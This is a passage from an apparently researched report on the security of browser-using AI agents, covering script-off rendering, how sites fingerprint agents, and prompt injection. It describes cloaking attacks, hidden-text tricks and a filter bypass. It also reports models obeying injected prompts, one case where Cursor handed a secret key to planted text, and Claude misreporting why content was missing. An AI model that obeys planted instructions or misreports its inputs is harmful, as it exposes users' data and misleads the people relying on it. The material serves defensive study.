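INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds. The cost roughly doubled, to just under half a cent. INTACT also can't compare values from different elements, so it may fail at a task such as choosing the cheapest of five kettles.

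Iqbal reports that INTACT lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks, but the true figure is probably higher. The model that made the plans also judged them, without carrying them out, and it couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of them. Of the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both planners' plans, it judged only the conventional planner's plan suitable on 40 (6.5%).

### The reply from supporters of isolation

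Supporters of isolation can reply that these rules run inside or beside a browser, so they depend on the browser being secure. The designers acknowledge this. Meng and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the browser, as does Iqbal, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude browser attacks from their guarantee.

Masking and Prismata decide what to hide by examining the page as the browser reports it, so code that had taken over the process that builds the page could give them false labels. CELLMATE would probably resist this attack better because its extension checks requests outside that process, but it still reads some values from the page, such as the total in a shopping cart. INTACT runs alongside the page's own scripts to record which script created each element, and Iqbal warns that one of those scripts could tamper with the record. An attacker who also escaped Chrome's sandbox could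 use the browser's logins directly, without having to persuade the agent.

For many tasks, an isolated browser with an empty profile is also simpler. On the kettle task, the agent would have no mail to open even if it followed the injected sentence, and nobody would have to write a rule.

The rules also take work to write and maintain. Meng and colleagues built their GitLab sitemap by hand to cover 51 of the site's functions, and developers would have to update it whenever those functions changed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner criticise CELLMATE for this burden and for its dependence on correct policies. Iqbal adds that websites adopt even established protections slowly, and that owners can't label in advance what outside scripts will add to their pages. Chrome and Prismata leave the decisions to models, which make mistakes. Asking the user has limits too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research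 showing that people pay less attention to permission requests when they see many of them.

These objections are weaker when the task involves the user's own accounts. An agent that answers email needs access to the mailbox, and a sandbox around the browser can't distinguish a reply that the user wants from one that a stranger requested in a message. A rule that lets the agent write only to people already in the conversation would at least stop it from forwarding the mailbox to someone else.

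## Whether the agent sees the page a person would see

Rules about what an agent may do with a page don't help much if the agent gets a different page from the one a person would see. If scripts are off, part of the page may never load. Whether or not scripts run, a site may recognise the agent and send it different content.

### What stops working without scripts

In *Breaking Bad*, Fouquet, Laperdrix and Rouvoy (2023) measured how much popular pages depend on their scripts. Over three days in March 2021, they opened 6,384 pages from 3,774 domains in two copies of Firefox, one with scripts on and one with scripts off. They took up to three pages per domain, usually the home page and two inner pages, because a home page may work quite differently from the rest of a site.

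Software can't easily detect a broken page, because a browser reports no error when a button does nothing. The researchers therefore wrote a browser extension that looks for elements whose HTML suggests they can't work without a script.

| Element | Sign that it needs a script | What happens with scripts off |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Its address is in a custom attribute that browsers ignore | A blank space or blurred placeholder appears |
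| Form | A field has no name, or the form has no way to submit | The server never receives what the visitor typed |
| Link used as a button | It has no destination | Nothing happens |
| Drop-down menu or folding section | Only a script can open it | The contents stay hidden |
| Loading screen | Only a script can remove it | It covers a page that may have loaded normally |

The extension also checks whether the page has any text and any styling of its own. Some elements are broken even when scripts run, so the researchers compared the two copies of each page:

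differential breakage = broken elements with scripts off − broken elements with scripts on

When one interactive element on a page failed, the others of its kind usually failed too. Developers tend to build all of a page's menus or buttons with the same framework, so either all of them depend on scripts or none do.

With scripts off, all the main features worked in the main section (the article or product, without the header, menus and footer) on 67% of pages. About 25% of pages had at least one broken interactive element in that section. On 43% of pages, everything the extension checked worked across the whole page. Shopping pages did worse than blogs, largely because they have more interactive elements in the main section, an average of 25.5 compared with 8.5 for blogs.

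The researchers also compared pairs of screenshots. Software sorted the pairs by how many pixels differed, and one researcher judged 150 pairs from each of the four most similar groups. Missing text or informative images counted as a loss, but missing adverts, cookie banners and decorative pictures didn't. They concluded that at least half of the pages lost no substantial information. The true share may be higher, because a cookie banner that covers the whole window makes two screenshots look very different even though the page is easier to read without it.

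These figures describe what a human visitor would lose, and an agent may lose more or less. A loading screen doesn't hinder an agent that reads the DOM as text, and such an agent can often read the contents of a closed menu. But the extension's test for text is weak, because any text passes. The kettle page would fail because its body is empty. If the shop added a menu and a footer to the HTML, the page would pass that test and still lack the price, the reviews and the description.

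The data is also old and covers only popular English-language pages, as Google ranked them for a user in the United States. In 2021, fewer than 3% of websites used React, a framework that by default builds pages in the browser. But some of the largest sites, including YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, were already largely unusable without scripts. An agent that spends most of its time on large sites will therefore lose more than these averages.

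### How much text a plain fetch misses

A newer study, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), measured the loss of text directly by requesting 7,293 pages in October 2026, both with a plain fetch and with headless Chromium. Of these pages, 4,795 were sources cited in a collection of expert-checked answers. The rest came from sites at different levels of popularity and from lists that site owners publish for AI tools.

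The server reported success for 60% of the plain fetches. According to a language model's labels, 20.9% of these successful responses lacked the page's main content. The share was 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites and 9.8% for pages that owners had listed for AI tools. The labels were somewhat too strict. A second model reviewed a sample from part of the data, which lowered the estimate for that part from 25.5% to 20.0%. A person checked 60 of the reviewed labels and, after discussing the disagreements, accepted all the verdicts on whether a page was usable.

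Scripts explain only some of these failures. At every level of popularity, the largest group was pages that had a menu and footer but no article or product, or that were missing much of their text. Others were bot checks, refusals or error pages. Among the cited sources, 8.2% of the successful responses were bot checks or refusals, and four publishing and document-sharing sites accounted for two-thirds of those. A research agent may therefore lose much more or much less than the average, depending on which publishers it needs.

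Zhang also requested made-up addresses, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned a success code. An agent that requests a withdrawn kettle's page from such a site may receive the home page with a success code, and running the scripts wouldn't necessarily reveal that it's the wrong page.

For pages where both methods returned real content, Zhang calculated how much of the rendered page was already in the plain fetch:

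retention = (share of sentences kept + share of numbers kept) ÷ 2

Median retention was 98.5%, so on a typical page of this kind, scripts add almost no text. But 17.3% of the pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers, and 2.3% lost more than half. A page can also score high while missing the one fact that matters. If the kettle page had 50 sentences and 10 numbers, and the plain fetch missed only the price, retention would be (100% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 95%. This can easily happen on sites whose scripts load the price separately.

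Running the scripts helped on some pages but not all. The plain fetch failed on 11.4% of the pages where the headless browser obtained the main content, while the headless browser failed on 6.5% of the pages where the plain fetch succeeded, mostly because rendering failed or the site sent it a refusal, an empty shell or a consent notice. Zhang also opened 50 pages in an ordinary desktop browser. On 3 of the 47 that allowed a comparison, the headless browser had missed content that a person could see. That sample is small, but it is the most direct evidence here on how closely a headless browser matches what a person sees.

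### Reading and acting

The 11.4% in Zhang's study is much lower than the third of pages on which Fouquet and colleagues found something broken, mainly because Zhang checked only whether the text had arrived, while Fouquet and colleagues also checked buttons, menus and forms. A broken "Add to basket" button stops an agent from buying the kettle but not from reporting its price.

An agent using a browser with scripts off can still submit ordinary forms, so it could complete a purchase if every step of the checkout used them. A plain fetch tool usually cannot submit forms, because it can only request addresses.

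Benchmarks for web agents may not show how much the choice affects whether tasks get finished. Zhang notes that they usually run on copies of sites that the researchers host themselves or on recorded snapshots. Agents tested this way don't face the bot checks and refusals that cause many failures on the live web.

AgentReady's *Benchmark v2* (2026) compared a plain fetch tool with a product the company sells, which can read rendered pages. Both were given 60 questions about 43 live sites, and GPT-4o judged the answers. On 18 questions about sites that depend heavily on scripts, the plain fetch answers contained 56% of the expected facts and the product's answers 76%. Over all 60 questions, the plain fetch was slightly ahead, at 78% to 75.9%. If every question counted equally, the plain fetch must have led by about 87% to 76% on the other 42.

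The size of the gain isn't reliable, because AgentReady chose the questions and has an interest in the result, and its product differs from a plain fetch in more than rendering. Still, the results fit the pattern in Zhang's measurements, where running scripts makes a large difference on a minority of pages and little or none on the rest. The benchmark tested only answers to questions, so it doesn't measure how well agents click, type or buy.

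### Failures that an agent doesn't notice

Missing content does less harm if the agent detects that it is missing, and a completely blank page is relatively easy to detect. In *AI Search and JavaScript Rendering*, the search consultant Gabe asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude for the first and last paragraphs of pages on a site that is blank without scripts. All three failed, and they usually reported the failure. ChatGPT correctly attributed it to the site's use of JavaScript. Perplexity sometimes reported that the site had denied it access, although the site wasn't blocking AI tools.

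Claude also noticed the gap in rhyannonjoy's test of a tutorial with its code examples in tabs, and correctly explained that the missing code needed scripts. But a model may notice that something is missing without knowing how much or why, and Claude's reports about what it had received weren't generally reliable. It estimated that another page contained about 14,000 characters, but the fetch had returned 25,925. *Platform Comparisons*, from the same project, adds that the tool also had a default length limit of about 20,700 characters, which Claude had obscured by blaming scripts for the missing text.

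Failures are much harder to notice when the HTML contains something plausible, like the false reference number in Search Engine World's test. The seven assistants that reported it had no sign that it was wrong. A shop could cause the same error by accident if its HTML lists the full price and a script then applies a discount.

AgentReady's *why web fetch fails ai agents* reports this pattern in the company's own results, where the plain fetch tool's worst fabrications, including false fees and meeting limits, were concentrated on pages it couldn't read. The company has a product to sell here too, but the explanation is credible because a model often remembers something about a well-known product and can fill a gap with an old price.

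Search services often don't warn users about such gaps. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to developers, along with ten consumer apps, between September and November 2026. They put unguessable codes on their own web pages, including some codes that appeared only after a script ran, and asked the services for them. They report that no service read content that depended on JavaScript, and that users weren't told. If this covers all ten apps, it conflicts with Search Engine World's finding that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned text built by scripts. Those companies may have changed their tools between the two tests, or they may run scripts only for some requests.

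The same researchers found other differences unrelated to scripts. xAI's tool read only the first 0.5 MB of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused copies of pages fetched for other users, so an answer could describe a page as it was 30 minutes to a day or more earlier. They also stored failed requests, which could keep a page out of answers after its owner had fixed it.

Unnoticed failures can also distort later work. Zhang checked 6,156 pairs of claims and cited sources to see whether each source had changed since an expert used it. When Zhang treated every successful response as the real page, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have changed without notice. Excluding the unusable responses reduced the figure to 5.8%. An agent that checks references with a plain fetch could wrongly accuse many writers of misquoting their sources.

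### How sites recognise agents

An agent that runs every script may still get a different page, because sites can often tell that it isn't a person. Besides reading the user-agent line, a site can check whether the visitor's network address belongs to a home connection or a data centre. Encrypted connections begin with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports. The list's contents and order vary between programs, which helps to identify the software. Once the page has loaded, its scripts can also collect details of the device and record how the visitor moves the mouse and types.

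In 2026, two research teams tested how well these clues identify AI agents. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent 12 tools to test websites they had built. Six were AI agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. The others were three simple download tools and three browser-control libraries, including Playwright. The researchers also visited the sites by hand. Leaving out the download tools, they trained a classifier on 80% of 1,370 visits and used it to identify the software behind the other 20%.

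In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the browsing agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent visited the same seven pages 30 times. On one page, a button appeared only when the mouse was over a panel, and on another, a confirmation appeared after a delay. Thirty people followed the same route, and three conventional crawlers explored the site.

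| Clues available to the site | Accuracy in Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | Not tested separately |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45% | 77%, with other connection settings |
| Request headers | Not tested separately | 82% |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 86% |
| Browser details, mostly read by scripts | 93% | Not tested |
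| Mouse, keyboard and page events | Not tested | 100% |
| All clues together | 99.3% | 100% |

Many of the clues were simple. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, and it identified itself in two headers. Skyvern's machines reported 32 processor cores. In the second study, every request from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents named headless Chrome in a header and left out the visitor's preferred language, which browsers normally send. Those three agents looked almost identical from the server's side, but they could be told apart by their mouse movements and typing.

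Attempts to hide often made agents easier to recognise. Crawl4AI's stealth mode made its visits appear to come from other websites and reported a notification permission value that no normal browser uses. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data centres, while its ordinary cloud mode used home connections.

Neither accuracy figure would carry over directly to a public website. In the first study, all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers. In the second, the 30 participants shared one of the researchers' laptops to protect their privacy. A classifier could learn to recognise those machines rather than how people in general differ from agents. Both teams also trained and tested their classifiers on the same agent versions, and agents change often. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine, the combined accuracy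 stayed at 100%, but only because behaviour on their specially designed pages was so distinctive.

The early results matter more for a site that has to decide quickly what to send. After three requests, the combined F1 score in the second study was just over 60%, far below the final result.

Turning scripts off denies a site the most informative clues, but the site hardly needs them to detect the agent. Kang and colleagues could identify all three conventional crawlers perfectly from their request headers alone, although none ran scripts. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their study because they typically fetch pages without running scripts, which makes them trivial to detect or block.

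### What a recognised agent receives

A site that recognises an agent usually refuses the request or sets it a test. In Zhang's crawl, 21.5% of the pages returned an explicit refusal to the plain fetch. The headless browser received a success code for 43.5% of those pages, but sometimes the code came with a bot check instead of the page.

Running scripts can help an agent get into a site it has permission to use, as well as load the content, because some tests require the visitor to run a script. Anubis, for example, makes the browser complete a calculation before it can open the site. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, all the browser-control libraries and AI agents got past Anubis, but none of the simple download tools did. OpenClaw passed every defence in the study, as did Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. ChatGPT Agent got stuck on a check by the web-security company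 Cloudflare that never finished.

Some bot defenses deliberately serve false content. Cloudflare offers site owners a tool called AI Labyrinth, which gives suspected bots links to AI-generated pages to waste their time and computing power. An agent that followed those links would be reading pages not meant for human visitors, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Attackers can use cloaking to hide a prompt injection from people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attack in which a site serves agents either a page that looks identical to the ordinary one but contains a hidden instruction, or a different page altogether. The agent may still complete its original task after obeying the instruction, so the user sees the expected answer and has no reason to investigate.

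Zychlinski tested the second version on an internal documentation site for programmers. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a request to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's machine, and the command to retrieve it. The coding assistant Cursor handed over the key with each of three models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of attempts, and newer models may be harder to trick.

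Cloaking doesn't need very accurate detection. If the site fails to recognise an agent, the agent gets the harmless page and the attacker loses one opportunity. If the site mistakes a person for an agent, that person may get a page that looks normal but contains invisible text. The attacker can also gather better evidence first by showing every visitor a harmless page, then using the visitor's behaviour to decide what to send next. Kang and colleagues suggest such an entrance page to help site owners protect their content, but it would work equally well for an attack.

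Visitors that run no scripts are just as exposed. The site that Ayush Paul built to extract personal details from Claude looked only at the user-agent line, which every fetch tool either fills in or leaves suspiciously empty. An attacker doesn't even need to detect the agent. If the kettle seller puts the injected sentence in the HTML of a page on the seller's own site, a script can delete it as soon as the page loads. People never see the sentence, and a headless browser with scripts on will probably miss it too, but a plain fetch passes it to the model. Search Engine World's test hid a false number this way.

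An attacker targeting a headless browser reverses the arrangement. The HTML is harmless, but a script checks for signs of automation, such as `navigator.webdriver`, a property that browsers set when a program controls them. The script requests the hostile text only if it finds such signs, so a plain fetch would miss the attack.

An operator could load each page with and without scripts and compare the results. This would expose both of the tricks just described, but it would also raise many false alarms, because the two versions of an ordinary page often differ. And if the site recognises both visitors as agents, it can send them the same hostile text. A better comparison would use a browser that looks like a person's, on an unrelated network. Zychlinski proposes security crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor, and also suggests that agents vary their own browser details to avoid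 recognition. The failures of the stealth modes suggest that varying these details convincingly is difficult.

The agents that websites recognise most easily are often the best isolated. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents in the cloud generally stood out more than those on a user's own computer, because they run on uniform machines and sometimes connect from data centres. An agent in the user's everyday browser shares that browser's network address and connection settings, so it is more likely to receive the page its user would see. But that browser also holds the user's cookies and logins. Browser Use and Skyvern send much of their cloud traffic through home internet connections in the United States, which disguises the network address without exposing a user's accounts. Scripts on the pages could still identify both agents from their browser details.

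## Whether turning scripts off reduces prompt injection

Turning scripts off blocks injected text that a script would add to the page, but not injected text already in the HTML. How much this helps depends on which method attackers use and on how much of the server's response the agent's software passes to the model.

### Where people put injected prompts

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and added results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. The phrases appeared 31,206 times, often in harmless places such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After a partly manual review, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections.

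Injections of this kind are rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one in 124,000. Site operators wrote 81% of them, mostly to hinder AI crawlers, and outside contributors to a site, such as job advertisers or the kettle's seller, wrote 18%. Over half of the injections were instructions to produce rubbish, such as random numbers, and thousands more were objections to the reuse of content or attempts to expose bots. Only 13 were attempts to steal data. The survey is therefore more useful for learning where people put instructions for AI than for judging how dangerous those instructions are.

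The largest group, 7,887 injections, was in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page. Another 2,892 were in comments, metadata and structured data (labelled facts that site owners embed for search engines). Together, these places held 70% of the injections, and browsers don't show their contents on the page. The other 4,608 were in HTML elements, which also hold a page's ordinary text.

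In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages with these 4,608 injections in headless Chrome and gave scripts 30 seconds to run. Styling hid 2,703 of the injections, and 236 were visible. Another 1,583 were missing from their pages, and 86 were on pages that didn't load. Some site owners had probably removed the missing text, but a script may have deleted it, or the site may have served the automated browser a different page.

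Censys and Shodan seem to have found mainly injections in headers, which probably raised the overall share in headers to 51%. In Common Crawl alone, it was about 45%. The figure of 236 visible injections may be too low, because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility guideline that a lot of readable grey text fails. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window as hidden, though a person might find some of it by scrolling.

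### What each kind of reader takes in

The software between the page and the model determines which of these injections the model receives. The table's counts for the HTML elements come from the January visit.

| What the software passes to the model | Headers (7,887) | Comments, metadata and structured data (2,892) | Hidden elements (2,703) | Visible elements (236) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
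| The page's HTML | No | Most | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text extracted from the HTML | No | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Accessibility tree | No | Few | Most | Yes |
| Screenshot | No | No | Few | Yes |

A tool that extracts plain text drops headers and comments, which held most of the injections in the survey. But it ignores styles, so it keeps hidden elements. The accessibility tree normally leaves out elements that a style rule removes from display, but only 281 of the hidden injections used such a rule. Most of the others were too small or too faint to notice, or were behind something else, and the tree would still contain them. A screenshot leaves out the most injections, although a model may be able to read text too faint for a person to notice.

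Turning scripts off changes almost nothing in this table, because every injection in the survey was already in the server's response. It often also changes the format the model receives, which can make things worse. If an operator replaced a browser that takes screenshots with a plain fetch, the number of injections reaching the model from these pages would rise from about 236 to 2,939.

### Whether models obey what they read

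Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed the prompts they had found. They took 100 different prompts, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 results by hand.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injected prompt | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
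| Whole response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page, made with Playwright | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The smallest models followed 8% of the prompts in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think this is because markup gives the model clues that a sentence is in a comment or a hidden element, while in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

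The errors make the HTML and whole-response formats look safer than they are, because these inputs were sometimes too long for the model, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injected prompt. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. That correction is probably too small, because the smallest models were both the easiest to trick and the most likely to fail on long inputs.

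The plain-text rate may be too low because extracting the text removes any prompt in a header or comment, so in some of those runs the model may never have received the instruction. The published rates don't separate these runs from the ones in which the model received the prompt but didn't follow it.

In six cases, a model warned about the injected prompt but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

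These figures aren't estimates of how often an attack on an agent would succeed, because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. Most of the prompts were also crude, fixed sentences not adapted to any particular agent. Johann Rehberger designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, and it succeeded far more often.

Many plain fetch tools convert pages to text or markdown, which removes the clues that seem to help models recognise hidden prompts. An operator can turn scripts off and still keep these clues by using a browser that produces a structured snapshot.

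### Discarding text that nobody can see

Software can also remove hidden text before the model reads the page. It first has to work out how the page would look, which a browser can do with scripts off. A plain fetch tool usually doesn't download stylesheets, so it can recognise only the hiding rules written into the HTML.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that runs in a browser extension. For each piece of text in the DOM, the filter reads the computed style of the element around it, and blocks the page if that element is less than 10% opaque or its font size is close to zero. A check takes well under a millisecond. Lan and Kaul didn't test the filter with page scripts off, but measuring opacity and font size doesn't depend on those scripts.

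The filter missed most of the attacks it was meant to catch. Of 1,000 test samples, 240 hid their instructions visually, and the filter stopped 89 attacks in all, so it caught at most 37% of the visual ones. Some samples hid text behind other parts of the page, which the published procedure doesn't check for.

The procedure also checks only the element directly around the text. In CSS, the stylesheet language, an element inside a transparent container is invisible, but its own opacity is still 100%. An attacker could probably get past the opacity check by wrapping the text in one more element inside the transparent one.

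The survey shows which checks a better filter would need. Many of the injections combined several methods, so these counts overlap:

| How the page hid the injection | Injections |
|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 |
| Another element covered it | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny text | 1,358 |
| Element almost without width or height | 851 |
| A style rule removed it from display | 281 |
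| Clipping | 108 |
| Behind other layers of the page | 29 |
| Transparency | 20 |
| Far off the edge of the page | 20 |

A filter that checked only transparency and font size would catch at most 1,378 of the 2,703 hidden injections, or about half. Khodayari and colleagues classified the rest with further measurements, such as querying the browser for the topmost element at a given point, and a filter could use the same tests.

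A stricter filter would also remove more legitimate text. Ordinary pages hide the contents of closed menus, and some include text only for screen readers. Lan and Kaul try to exempt accessibility labels and text that is simply further down the page. With scripts off, the filter also runs on an unfinished page, so it might discard an article that the site's styles hide until a script reveals it, or keep a sentence that a script would have hidden.

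Visibility checks don't help against an instruction in plain view, such as a sentence in the middle of the kettle's description. This filter also can't read text inside images, and it blocked none of the prompts that Lan and Kaul split into single-character elements to test it. Their system's two further layers, a language model that looks for manipulation and a fixed set of rules for the agent's actions, stopped all the split prompts. With all three layers, fewer than 1% of the attacks in the main test succeeded.

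### Prompts that scripts assemble

Common Crawl saves what servers send and doesn't run the pages' scripts, so the survey misses prompts that appear only at run time. Some prompts are loaded this way as a deliberate trick, while others are in comments and reviews that a script loads after the page opens, as on the kettle page. Users' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8% of the injections found in Common Crawl, but the true share may be higher. Turning scripts off would block the injections that scripts load, but it would also remove the honest reviews.

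Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a page that contained prompts of both kinds. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments, and made 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the scam. Some of the prompts were in the HTML, as zero-size text or white text on a white background. A script decoded others after a delay and added them to the page where visitors wouldn't see them. The script also drew text on a canvas, an area of the page for graphics, where a search of the DOM wouldn't find it.

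The delay was meant to outlast security scanners that watch a page only briefly. With scripts off, the decoded prompts would not have appeared, but those in the HTML would have remained. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack deceived an AI system that checks adverts.

In another case, the prompt was in a company website's script file and instructed AI agents to sign the user up for a paid plan. An agent that didn't load the file would not have received the instruction.

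Unit 42 also published the share of each delivery method among the prompts it had detected:

| Delivery method | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Visible text | 37.8% |
| Inside an HTML attribute | 19.8% |
| A style rule removes it from display | 16.9% |
| Zero size | 6.5% |
| Same colour as the background | 4.9% |
| Off-screen | 3.5% |
| Other | 10.6% |

The table doesn't list prompts assembled at run time separately. If Unit 42 counted them apart from the listed methods, they account for at most the 10.6% under "Other". But a script can also insert visible or off-screen text, so some may be counted under those methods instead. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of prompts behind these percentages.

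Both sources suggest that most injected prompts don't need a script, but both probably undercount those that do. The survey couldn't find them, and attackers assemble prompts at run time partly to avoid detection. The share of prompts that need a script could also grow if more operators leave scripts on and scan only the original HTML.

The two sources differ more on visibility. Over a third of Unit 42's prompts were visible, compared with 8% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues could still find in HTML elements. Unit 42 draws on its own security data, which may include more scams and fewer messages to crawlers. It also counts text in page footers as visible, which Khodayari and colleagues may have counted as hidden because a visitor has to scroll to reach it. If Unit 42's figure is closer to what agents encounter, a filter that removed all hidden text would still let through more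 than a third of the prompts.

### Pages that change before the agent acts

A running script can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a kettle if it costs less than $50. The agent sees a price of $45, but while it is deciding whether to buy, a script changes the price to $70. The agent then clicks "Buy" without checking the price again.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) defines the gap for agents that work from screenshots:

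gap = time of the click − time of the screenshot

The gap is at least as long as the model takes to respond. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, which is long enough for a script to change the page. The change doesn't have to be malicious. On the Forbes home page, the researchers saw an advert load late and cover part of the area where an agent was about to click.

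They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The cases covered three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link | 7 of 10 |
| The data | The price rises above the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
| The time left | A one-time login code expires | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes choose an element in the DOM rather than a point on the screen. If a pop-up covers the link, their click still goes to the link. One agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks at screen coordinates, and it failed, as did the agents that use only screenshots. Choosing an element doesn't help when the price changes, because the "Buy" button is still the same element.

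Turning scripts off would prevent many, but not all, of these changes, since most pages need a script to update a price or open a pop-up. A style rule can still animate something so that it covers a button after a few seconds, and an image that loads late can move the button. The shop can also raise the price on its server while the page still shows the old one, and a login code expires whether or not the page runs scripts. Jiang and colleagues didn't test any agents with scripts off, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

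An agent that needs scripts can check the page for changes just before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added such a check to a sample agent from OpenAI. While the model chooses an action, the software uses two standard browser functions to record changes to the page's elements and their sizes. If it has recorded a relevant change by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

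The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and, in ten runs of each case, none with it. Just telling the model to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to about 0.13. The remaining gap would be hard for an attacker to hit because the model's response time varies.

The check is likely to interrupt agents often on busy pages. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a rotating advert unrelated to the agent's next click can trigger it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't report how often it happens. They suggest that browsers let an agent submit an action with a condition, such as the identity and position of the button it intends to click. The browser would act only if the condition still held, which would close the remaining gap. No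 browser offers agents a general function of this kind yet.

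## How often the isolation fails

An agent that runs a page's scripts relies on the browser and the machine it runs on to contain them. Both have flaws, many of them publicly documented. These records mainly cover what researchers have found, and contain much less about how often hostile pages have broken out of an agent's browser.

### Simulated pages in the agent's own process

Simulated browsers that run inside an agent's own program have the weakest boundary, and it has failed as their design suggests it would. In happy-dom version 19 and earlier, a hostile script could escape the simulated page and run code on the operator's machine, according to *CVE-2025-61927 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of publicly known security flaws. happy-dom relied on a Node.js feature called a VM context, which "is not an isolated environment".

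According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61927* (2025), what the script could do depended on how the surrounding program loaded its modules. If the program used the older of Node's two methods, the script could get the function that loads modules and use it to load Node modules that can read files and start other programs.

happy-dom also ran scripts by default, which its users may not have realised. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-61927* (2025) reports that version 20 fixed the problem by turning them off by default. An agent that needs the kettle's price has to turn them on again, and it is then probably about as exposed as before.

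vm2 is a library that tries to provide the isolation that a VM context lacks. It filters the objects that pass between the untrusted code and the program around it. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, records an escape that the developers fixed in version 3.10.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes another, fixed in 3.10.5, and OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) a third, fixed in 3.11.0. All three have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. VPN Central's *Critical vm2 flaws let attackers escape Node.js sandboxes and run host commands* treats every release before 3.11.2 as risky, so an operator who installed the first fix needed at least three more.

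Each of these escapes used a path that the filter didn't cover. One used an error type recently added to JavaScript, and another worked only in Node 25. A filter that covers every path when it is written can therefore become incomplete as the language gains features.

Running the agent's whole program in a disposable machine would have protected the operator's other systems from all of these escapes, but not anything the program held, such as the access key for its language model, because the attacker reaches that program first.

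### Chrome flaws that attackers have used

Google announces when it knows that an exploit for a Chrome flaw exists "in the wild", meaning outside research. International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts eight such zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) from January to 9 November 2026, and eight in all of 2025.

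Two of the eight flaws from 2026 date from March, and the news reports list them only by number. The other six were in these parts of the browser:

| Fixed in 2026 | Where the flaw was | Where the attacker's code would run |
|---|---|---|
| February | CSS code that handles fonts | Inside the sandbox |
| April | Dawn, which handles graphics for web pages | Not stated |
| June | V8 | Inside the sandbox |
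| 3 September | V8 | Inside the sandbox |
| 8 September | V8 | Inside the sandbox |
| 9 November | XML code | Not stated |

V8, the JavaScript engine, therefore accounts for at least three of the eight and at most five. Scripts probably mattered in two flaws outside V8 as well. ThaiCERT's *Google Releases Patch for Fourth Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Dawn, which serves an interface that pages use through JavaScript. The February flaw was in an object that lets scripts read a stylesheet's font settings. Turning scripts off would probably have blocked five of the six. The XML flaw is less clear, because Chrome can parse XML without running a script.

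Turning off only the just-in-time compiler would have helped less. It might have avoided the flaw that Google fixed on 3 September. Salvatore Gulizia, who reported that flaw and is quoted in Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026), traced it to V8's compilers. The short descriptions of the other two V8 flaws don't mention the compiler.

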